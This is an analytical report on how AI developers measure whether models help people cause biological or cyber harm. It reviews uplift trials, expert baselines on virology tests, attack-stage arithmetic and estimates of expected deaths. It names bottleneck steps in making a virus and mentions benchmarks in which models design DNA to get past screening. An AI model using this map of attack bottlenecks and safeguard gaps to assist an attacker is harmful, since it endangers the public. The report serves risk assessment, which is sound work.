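Criminals who can't break into a company can buy stolen passwords from someone who can. A model's failure on a test of breaking in therefore shows little about the danger from criminals who can afford to buy access. In the arithmetic above, buying access is an alternative route that may work much more often than the one the developer tested.

Murray and colleagues faced this problem when they modeled the brokers who sell such access. They studied the brokers' work in detail but made rough assumptions about the later stage, when buyers use the passwords and cause most of the harm. They also modeled only one use, ransomware, although buyers have others. They suggest linking models so that the end of the broker's attack becomes the start of the buyer's.

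Attackers can also change course in response to defenses. In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed a Department of Homeland Security model of attacks with 28 biological agents. Experts had supplied probabilities for each choice a terrorist might make, as one would for storms or earthquakes. The reviewers objected that terrorists look for weak points and adapt to exploit them, so their choices should be an output of the analysis rather than an input. They advised against using the model for decisions until the department had fixed this and other faults. Similarly, an AI safeguard that blocks help with one route may send attackers to another, and a developer that checks only the first route will overrate the safeguard.

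### Skills that go together

Suppose one team in ten can manage production and one in ten can manage delivery. If these are the same teams, the chance of managing both is 10%, not the 1% that comes from multiplying the two figures. Multiplying gives the right answer if the second figure is the chance of delivery for teams that have already managed production, which here is 100%. Anterola and colleagues also propose separate estimates for each type of actor, so that experts do not average novices with specialists.

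The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this mistake part of a "multiple-stage fallacy" (recounted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, 2016). He also warned that people who avoid assigning very high probabilities can make anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages (quoted in *multiple stage fallacy*). For example, ten steps at 80% each have a combined probability of about 11%.

Reactor safety analysts used long chains of this kind in the 1970s, when a three-year US study estimated the chance of a nuclear meltdown by tracing meltdowns back to combinations of smaller failures. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the study's summary presented very low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. Outside reviewers later praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible".

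Murray and colleagues also had to choose how finely to divide an attack. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but a detailed list leaves out some real routes, and experts may each picture a different attack. The team therefore avoids splitting a stage when data already exist on how often attackers get through it.

Correlated skills can also make a narrow test more useful. A model that solves hard virology problems is probably better at other stages too, so its score is some evidence of how much it would help at stages nobody tested. Murray and colleagues encourage experts to reason this way, inferring a model's broader abilities from the hardest task it can do. The inference is riskier when a low score is used as evidence of safety. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, an attacker could combine a model that is good at generating ideas with one that is good at carrying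 them out, and so get past a bottleneck that neither model could overcome alone.

### Threats that nobody listed

A model can also be dangerous in a way that the experts did not consider. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, points out that different combinations of abilities can usually produce the same threat, and a model needs only one combination. A low score therefore rules out only the combinations that depend on the tested ability.

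Developers can avoid guessing which step is the bottleneck by having people attempt a large part of an attack in a safe simulation, some with the model and some without. Help at any of the simulated steps then counts toward the result, but someone still has to choose the scenario.

Attacks that do not happen today are hard to quantify. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero, so an analyst has to guess how many attacks AI would cause. They treat threats that nobody has yet imagined as outside their method.

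Developers can partly guard against threats they haven't identified. According to the Forum, they may decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a certain jump in general performance or a certain amount of time, even if a model seems far from every threshold. This gives experts a reason to look again for dangers they missed, though the protection still depends on experts finding them.

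## Uplift trials: what people can do with AI that they could not do without it

An uplift trial is the most direct way to find out whether an AI model gets people past a bottleneck. Researchers give one group of people a task and an AI model, give a similar group the same task without the model, and compare how many succeed. The result is closer to real-world harm than the model's own test score because the trial also tests the user, who may ask poor questions, believe wrong answers or lack the manual skill to follow good ones.

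### How a trial works

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five, the control group, to use the internet alone. Everyone had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, and a chemical analysis showed whether they had succeeded. Three of the five AI users succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five controls.

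With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance. If people picked their own group, the more technically minded might pick AI, and their talent would look like an effect of the model.

The control group's tools determine what the trial measures. Comparing AI users with people who have only the internet measures what AI adds to search engines and videos, while comparing them with people who have last year's model would measure only what the new model adds to the old one. Anthropic and Meta differed on this choice of baseline. An internet-only group is getting harder to arrange because researchers have to block the AI answers that search engines now put above their results.

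Random assignment leaves some luck in the result. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten employees were going to succeed whatever tools they had, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. This figure is a P value, the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI has no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the P value is below 5%, and the pilot's was far above that. Staff had also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The paper reports that four AI users and three controls had succeeded after a second attempt, although its description of the second attempts adds up to only two controls.

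Romero-Severson and colleagues think that trials like theirs will usually be too small for formal significance tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail where people get stuck and how the AI helps or misleads them. In an early version of the pilot, for example, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Such observations can help developers design safeguards, but are of little use for choosing a cutoff, which requires some idea of how large the effect is.

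### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of this kind took place between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA (cloning), and producing a virus. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and were given a goal for each task, but they had no instructions and could not ask anyone for help.

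The 77 people in the AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions turned off. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and online forums, which they could read but not post to. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

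The team registered its main outcome in advance as the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) and five of the 76 controls (6.6%) did so. The P value was 0.759, so a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about three-quarters of the time if AI made no difference.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio | P value |
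|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Using a pipette | 82% | 78% | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.290 |

A result like this can mean either that AI did not help or that the trial was too small to detect the help. The team had expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of AI users to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group give a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But far fewer people succeeded, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion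 rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, according to the formula behind the original plan.

The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than an outcome registered in advance, but it is still a better guide to the size of the effect than a comparison of four people with five.

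AI users also got further on tasks they did not finish. Their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each step builds on the one before. If more AI users start a task, their group will tend to lead at the later steps too, even if AI doesn't help them after the start.

Accounts of the trial disagree about whether AI significantly improved cell culture. The improvement was not statistically significant among everyone the team randomized (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users and 63% of controls succeeded (P = 0.025). The comparison of everyone is more trustworthy because AI could have affected who stayed. If it had led the weakest novices to quit, for example, the remaining AI users would have had a higher success rate even if AI hadn't helped them. The same number stayed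 in each group, 64, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the same kinds of people left. The team also tested four individual tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect, four independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. However, AI users also completed cell culture about six days sooner (P = 0.02). AI probably helped somewhat with this task, but the trial does not establish that it did.

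### Ratios and differences

Which task AI helped with most depends on how the gain is measured. AI users were 1.58 times as likely to succeed at measuring RNA, the largest ratio for any task, but their success rate was only 3.8 percentage points higher. The largest percentage-point gain was in cell culture, at 13.6 points.

Expected harm depends on the difference between success rates with and without AI. If 100 people a year attempted each task, a gain of 13.6 percentage points would produce about 14 more successes, and a gain of 3.8 points about four. But the trial's tasks are much easier than a real attack, so analysts cannot apply these differences to one directly. The ratio of the two success rates is more likely to carry over. Because the chances for each step of an attack multiply, making one step 1.5 times as likely to succeed makes the whole attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed.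 An analyst can therefore take the ratio from a trial and the baseline from another source. This works only if AI would help by the same ratio with the real version of the step, and an easy task can hide a large effect. Because 55% of controls succeeded at cell culture, the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8.

Ratios of success rates are unreliable when very few people in the control group succeed. If two more AI users had completed the core tasks in Active Site's trial, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and AI would have appeared to help. The 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled them.

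The same result is much more precise when expressed as a difference. The range runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better, so the trial all but ruled out the gain of nearly 22 points that it was designed to detect. That should reassure anyone who feared that mid-2025 models could turn a large share of novices into competent virologists. But the trial cannot rule out a rise from one success in 1,000 attempts to three in 1,000, which would triple expected harm.

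### Trials on a computer

Trials done entirely on a computer ("in silico") have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm. One group could use several leading AI models from the first half of 2025, and the other could use the internet but no AI.

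With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The two ratios are close when success is rare, but the gap grows as success becomes more common. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would be 4 and the ordinary ratio only 1.6. A developer that uses an odds ratio in place of the ordinary ratio in a formula for expected harm will overstate the harm.

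The evidence is also thinner than it might seem from the total of 57 participants, because they were split between different tasks. Ten people, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, did all the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between AI and no AI from task to task. The other 47 did coding and design problems, typically one each. Accuracy on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, rose from 5% to 28% with AI, but only the group of ten took it. Because these ten worked both with and without AI, each could be compared with themselves, so differences in talent matter less.

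AI made no clear difference on one of the eight tests, a virology design problem on which controls scored 58% and AI users 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the paper that described the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the benefit of using AI. If so, AI would have helped mainly by finding that paper, which a determined attacker might manage without AI.

On most of the tests, the models alone scored higher than novices using them. On one test, the models averaged 61% and novices using them averaged 42%. Either the novices did not know how to use the models well or they overruled correct answers. Testing the model alone would therefore overstate what these users could do, though it may reasonably indicate what they could do after more practice.

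Most of the models were from the same generation as those in Active Site's trial. Novices using them did about 3.4 times as well on a computer and perhaps 1.4 times as well in a laboratory. The people and the tasks differed, so the laboratory may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat uplift on written problems as uplift in physically making something.

The first well-known trials were also on paper. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about the stages of a biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The same month, RAND, a US research institute, published a study in which 36 people planned biological attacks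 in small teams. Compared with teams that had only the internet, teams with one AI model did slightly worse and teams with another did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's participants used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests, while RAND's used public versions of the models and struggled with refusals. Both studies tested models that are now long out of date.

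Developers have since found larger effects among experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on safety tests published with the model in late 2025, describes a trial in which biology PhDs planned how to reconstruct a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 participants in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. Novices also planned better with AI in an earlier Anthropic trial, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

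In the Mythos Preview trial, the model raised experts' average score by a factor of 1.7, but the graders judged no plan from either group fully viable. Expected harm depends on the chance of success, and a plan with most of its steps right may have no chance at all. Multiplying the baseline risk by 1.7 would therefore be a mistake. The higher score does show that experts with AI are closer to a workable plan, so a somewhat better model might get them there.

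### Whether hands-on skill was the barrier

The models in Active Site's trial did very well on written tests, and OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. Many readers concluded that novices failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If that is right, developers could tolerate much higher scores on written tests, because better advice would not give novices that know-how.

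In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a closer analysis of the cloning task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose a suitable method and pick the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. Sixty of the 77 AI users requested materials, and Active Site recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if 44 people had known what to do but failed to do it.

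Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked these records against the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, only 33 people used the right materials, and four of those used the wrong method, which leaves 29 who reached the hands-on step with a workable plan. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of 56.

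The reanalysis also found that the AI models had often given the wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the cloning task, substantially more than the 18% of controls.

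This calculation is probably too optimistic. People who found the right plan despite bad advice may have been more capable, and the others might have failed in the laboratory even with the right plan. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans accept this and describe the success rate as possibly "as high as" 41%. Even among the 29 with a workable plan, 17 failed. Their reanalysis removes much of the evidence that a lack of hands-on skill stopped people in this task, but it doesn't show that skill was unimportant. Testing the prediction that newer models would help more would require a trial of those models.

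In a SecureBio paper from late October, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. A person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They point to the thousands of students, some still in high school, who each year enter an international competition to engineer living things. However, most of those students have teachers and supportive institutions, which a lone attacker would lack.

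Active Site's data partly support them. In the control group, which had neither AI nor a teacher, 78% learned to use a pipette accurately and 55% learned to culture cells. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Virus production was much harder. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could try it, and even with AI, only about a quarter of those who succeeded went on to produce the virus.

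Hong and colleagues allow for several explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see a technique, not just read about it. The researchers also report that models often gave wrong answers in the cloning task and that novices may not have known enough to notice.

The right cutoff depends on which explanation is correct. If bad advice was the main problem, uplift should increase as models improve, and scores on a test of whether a model gives confused beginners correct, complete advice would be a good warning sign. If manual skill was the main problem, scores on that test could keep rising for some time while the danger from novices stayed about the same. The cloning reanalysis favors the first explanation for one task, but repeating Active Site's trial with current models would be a much better test.

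### What a trial can support

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a harmless substitute. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating AI safety tests like any other experiment and asking which claims the measurement supports. For example, finding errors planted in a laboratory protocol is a different task from helping a user whose experiment has failed.

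Active Site measured whether novices could do separate tasks in a well-stocked laboratory. The participants did not have to buy materials, set up equipment or connect the tasks into one process, and their virus was easier to make than influenza. A novice outside the trial would therefore be less likely to succeed than the participants were. It is unknown whether AI would help more or less with the steps the trial left out than with the tasks it tested.

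The participants also differed from attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They worked for hourly pay and a completion bonus, while an attacker might be more determined, or more distracted by the fear of getting caught. They had 156 hours and could not study at home. With a year, more people in both groups would probably succeed. If AI mainly saves time, as the cell-culture result suggests, its advantage would then shrink. But if AI users were on the way to solving steps that controls would never solve, the advantage would grow. Many people in the AI group made limited use of it, and 40% never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Heavier users were no more successful at cell culture, though, so more use alone might not have changed much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

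Neither laboratory trial tested trained scientists. Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, says a trial with teams of experts would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the goal is something new, and the research itself could be dangerous. A developer therefore can't use a novice trial to justify its cutoff for a threshold about experts, such as the higher of Anthropic's two biological thresholds.

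Trials are also slow and expensive. Active Site's cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, most people had stopped using the models it tested. Righetti does not expect developers to delay every release for a trial. He proposes running one about twice a year, partly to check whether the quick tests developers use between trials are a good guide to real uplift. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its test scores suggested, the developer can tighten its safeguards. He points out that this works only when a release can be undone, and a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

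To support a cutoff, a trial would have to link uplift to a model's score. Active Site's trial does not do this, because participants could switch freely between models from three companies and the result cannot be attributed to any one model. To show that 60% on a virology test is a better cutoff than 50% or 70%, researchers would need separate groups using models with about those scores. Righetti says that adding another model is easy once the participants are there, but detecting small differences takes many participants. If 20% of novices succeeded with a model that scores 60% and 30% with one that scores 70%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Trials of the size run so far can show whether models in a broad range of scores help people a lot, but not where in that range a cutoff should go.

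A positive result would be easier to act on than a negative one. If novices with a certain model often completed a realistic bottleneck step and controls rarely did, that would be a strong reason to set the cutoff no higher than that model's score. A trial that finds no significant effect is a weaker reason to leave safeguards off, because it covers only one kind of user, one set of tasks and models that may already be old. With a few dozen people per group, it also rules out only large effects.

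Righetti also argues that developers should start building safeguards before a trial gives a positive result, because the filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took months to develop. Using the filters early also lets developers reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions that are blocked by mistake. Developers would therefore need two cutoffs, a lower score at which they begin work on safeguards and a higher one at which the safeguards must be running.

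## Expert baselines: comparing a model's score with specialists' scores

An expert baseline is the score that human specialists get on the same test as a model. It costs far less than an uplift trial, because researchers can test the specialists once and compare every new model with the result. It also makes a model's score easier to interpret. For example, a score of 44% on a virology test means more to most people once they learn that virologists average half that.

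Developers often use the baseline as a cutoff too. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Experts can do the dangerous task.
2. The model matches experts on a test of the knowledge that the task requires.
3. A novice can get that knowledge from the model and use it as an expert would.

If all three are true, the model can bring a novice to expert level. A test score is direct evidence only of whether the model matches experts, and that comparison depends heavily on how researchers tested the experts.

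### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known baseline in biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images. The questions cover practical problems, such as working out why an experiment failed, and many came from difficulties the virologists had met in their own work. The writers avoided overtly hazardous material and questions that people could easily answer with a web search.

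Virologists then took the test. Each answered questions in their own specialty that they had not written or reviewed, and they could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%.

Strict scoring helps explain why the specialists' score seems low. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct one and no others. If a question has five statements and someone has an independent 74% chance of judging each one correctly, they will get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). By the same calculation, a model that scores 52% would be judging about 88% of the statements correctly. The model is clearly better, but its lead is larger in test scores than in the share of statements judged correctly.

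GPT-4o, from 2024, did better than 53% of the experts, and about a year later o3 outscored nearly all of them. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. A revised version of the test from July 2026 has 107 questions without images. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions, and the best of 13 open models in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored 56.4%.

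### How Anthropic turned experts' scores into cutoffs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used the experts' average virology score of 22.1% as a cutoff. Both models passed it, as the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 already had, but Anthropic applied its stricter biological safeguards only to Opus 4, so the virology score can't have determined which model got them. Anthropic also had an uplift trial and reports from biosecurity specialists who had questioned the models at length, and both showed a larger difference between Opus 4 and the others.

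The same document set a much higher cutoff for another test. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, had written 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared models' answers with those that people with relevant PhDs had given in 2024. A model would reach the cutoff if it matched or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Opus 4 did so on 17.

A model as good as the experts would beat them on about half of the 33 questions, or 16 or 17. Opus 4 scored 17, so it was roughly level with the experts but far below the cutoff of 27. A model with an even chance of beating the experts on each question would reach 27 about once in 6,000 attempts. On the virology test, by contrast, a model only had to equal the average expert to reach the cutoff. Anthropic also thought the 33-question test was unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Two older models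 had each scored 18, one more than Opus 4.

Anthropic used a third kind of expert comparison for LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of biology research skills from the research organization FutureHouse. A model had to reach human level on all four parts that Anthropic selected: reading figures, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning how to clone DNA. Opus 4 reached human level on every part except reading figures, where it scored well below it. Requiring all four makes sense only if an attacker needs the model's help with all four, and an attacker who can read figures doesn't need a model to do it.

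### Which experts, and under what conditions

Models can pass the median expert's score years before any model passes the best expert's. On the virology test, GPT-4o passed the median in 2024, but the first model SecureBio found to beat every expert was Gemini 3.1 Pro, in early 2026.

OpenAI's December 2024 results for o1 show the same problem within a single test. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI gave baselines of 57% for the median expert and 80% for the experts' consensus. Every model it tested beat the median, but none beat the consensus. The median is a reasonable comparison if the worry is that a model could replace one knowledgeable adviser. The consensus is closer to what a group of specialists could offer.

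AI Frontiers criticizes some companies for now setting cutoffs so high that real virologists, who have the skills to cause serious harm, would count as "not concerning enough". Even a cutoff at the virologists' average score, 22.1%, may be too high. If some virologists who score 15% could do the dangerous task, a model that provides the same help at that score would fall below the cutoff. On a similar question about police recruits, the court in *Lanning* required the cutoff to reflect the minimum qualifications necessary for the job, which may be well below the average of the people who do it.

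The form of the questions also affects scores. OpenAI and Google DeepMind first reported results on an easier version of the virology test that asks for a single correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on this version, so the newer model seemed no better. On the stricter version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The experts' 22.1% comes from the stricter version, so comparing it with 59% greatly overstates the models' lead.

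A model can also score lower relative to experts when the question format is harder. On LAB-Bench's multiple-choice protocol questions, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%. OpenAI rewrote these questions to require written answers, which it considered harder and more realistic. A newer model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 43.8% on the rewritten questions, below the expert baseline of 54%. Choosing a correct answer from a list is easier than producing one, and an attacker whose experiment has failed would have to produce one.

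The experts' own working conditions get less attention. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state how many experts took part, their specialties and how researchers recruited them. Developers should also report how much time the experts had, which tools they could use and what motivated them to do well. Rushed or unmotivated experts score too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. If more time and better pay had raised the virologists' average to 35%, o1's score of 35% would have equaled theirs instead of beating it by 13 points.

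McCaslin and colleagues also want a margin of error for the human score, because groups of experts are often small. In their hypothetical example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% range from about 52% to 72%. If a developer set its cutoff at 62%, that cutoff could easily be several points too high or too low before any model is tested.

The virologists answered questions only in their own specialties and would presumably have scored lower on the rest, so their 22.1% is a demanding baseline for a model, which has to answer every question. The baseline is appropriate if an attacker would otherwise need a specialist in a particular virus. If the attacker's project spans several fields, a model's breadth could be an advantage that no single expert has, and comparing its score with the specialists' would understate that advantage.

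Giving each expert only some of the questions also makes individual scores erratic. On World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of very rare knowledge, the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

### From the test to the task

Nobody has checked whether the virologists who took the test could make a weapon. They are a reasonable stand-in for people who could, because a virologist who answers such questions well has usually spent years in a laboratory. A person's score is therefore a sign of other abilities that the test does not measure, but a model can get the same score without having any of them.

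The model's user would have to supply what is missing, and the uplift trials suggest that this is hard. With AI, Zhang and colleagues' novices averaged 28% on the virology test, above the experts' 22.1%, but similar models did not help Active Site's novices complete the core laboratory tasks more often. Novices can apparently beat an expert baseline on a written test without becoming able to do an expert's work.

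In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous. If an attack requires solving problems like those on the test, a model that can't solve them can't help much with that part of the attack. But even with help from a model that can, the attacker may still lack a laboratory, materials or the manual skill to use them.

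A low score is more reassuring on some tests than on others. Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than LAB-Bench, whose protocol questions require a model to find errors that the test's writers inserted into published protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so a model that misses the errors might be almost as useful to an attacker as one that finds them.

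A low score can also reflect refusals rather than a lack of capability. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%.

### Whether a high score still justifies caution

A developer can reply that it doesn't need proof of danger to add safeguards. If it planned to cite a low score as evidence that a model was safe, it loses that evidence when the model outscores the experts. Anthropic reasoned this way about its tests as a whole when it released Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold, but it could no longer rule that out.

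Ho and Berg largely agree. They found no strong evidence in companies' tests that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But the tests made the danger plausible, and Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards. This is a sound argument for precaution, particularly when the harm could be enormous and the alternative is waiting for a year-long laboratory trial.

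The argument is less useful for choosing between levels of safeguards, because it applies equally to every model above the baseline. It also doesn't rule out the opposite decision. Reflection AI's Beam, whose weights anyone can download, beat the expert reference on all four biology knowledge tests the company ran in 2026, but the company judged Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons to be "Limited". It noted that such tests do not show whether a model improves a user's work in a laboratory, which is true whatever the model scores, even 100%.

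### When every new model beats the experts

By 2026 the strongest models also scored well above experts on SecureBio's newer tests. The table gives SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 and Reflection AI's results for the best open model on each test. The two organizations may have used slightly different versions of the same test.

| Test | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 version | 22.1% (average) | 52.0% | not tested |
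| Virology Capabilities Test, 2026 version, text only | 21.1% | not tested | 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | below 33% (median) | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | below 31% (median) | 64.7% | 61.0% |
| World-Class Biology | below 14% (average) | 53.2% | 47.9% |

Anthropic called the virology test saturated in 2025 because even Sonnet 3.7 had passed the human baseline. The best scores are still between 50% and 60%, so the test still shows differences between models, but comparing the leading models with experts no longer does because they all pass the baseline. A developer could raise its cutoff to 60% or 70%, but it would need other evidence that more harm begins there, because those scores don't correspond to the performance of any group of people.

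Some developers compare a new model with older models instead of with specialists. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can lead to the same "risk creep" as measuring each model's added harm against models already on the market. Anthropic had the same worry about a set of "creative biology" questions, which had no human baseline when it tested Opus 4. SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%, and Sonnet 3.7 already seemed to exceed that. Anthropic used the questions only as a weak signal of progress between models, not as strong evidence that a model was safe.

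Evaluators have also moved from questions to longer tasks. In SecureBio's ABC-Bench, a model with software tools has to design DNA fragments, get them past a screening program and write instructions for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 also beat the median expert on this benchmark, although it refused some of the work. On a related set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

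OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, from November 2026, goes further. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several new tests:

- Bio-Probe asks a model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, so it can't have learned the answers from the internet.
- EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and scores their novelty separately from their accuracy.
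- A simulated laboratory project, designed to represent several weeks of work, has a model plan experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes with no further guidance.

These tasks are closer to an expert's actual work than multiple-choice questions, and more relevant to whether a model could help trained scientists do something new. OpenAI still regards them as exploratory and does not yet know what result on the simulated project would be concerning.

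OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. The experts judged it weak at coming up with new biological threats. Unlike a fixed test, experts can follow up on a worrying answer. But another pair might have asked different questions or reached a different conclusion, and the exercise produces no score to compare with a cutoff.

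Where a human baseline is missing or no longer useful, McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts, over several rounds, which scores would concern them. This would give developers a threshold, but it would depend on the experts' predictions about what a model with that score could help people do. Those predictions are much harder to check than the experts' answers to a virology question.

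## From a biology result to expected deaths

An uplift trial might find that an AI model enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make a virus. Estimating how many more people would die as a result is a separate step. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes that estimate for a single threat model.

The attacker in this threat model is a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. The attacker makes and releases a known virus. Righetti counts the result as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax, so his figures are closer to a lower bound on a given AI model's biological risk than to a full account.

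### The findings that trigger the estimate

Righetti asks how the risk would change if researchers made two findings. One would come from an uplift trial in which AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) who can make an influenza virus from start to finish. The 100 participants would get three months, basic laboratory access and $100,000, whether or not they had current AI. The control group could use the internet and AI models about as good as the best of 2023, so the trial would measure uplift against a fixed baseline.

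The other finding would be that judges chosen by the US national security community gave an average score of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory", to attack plans that graduates wrote with AI. In RAND's earlier study, plans by teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

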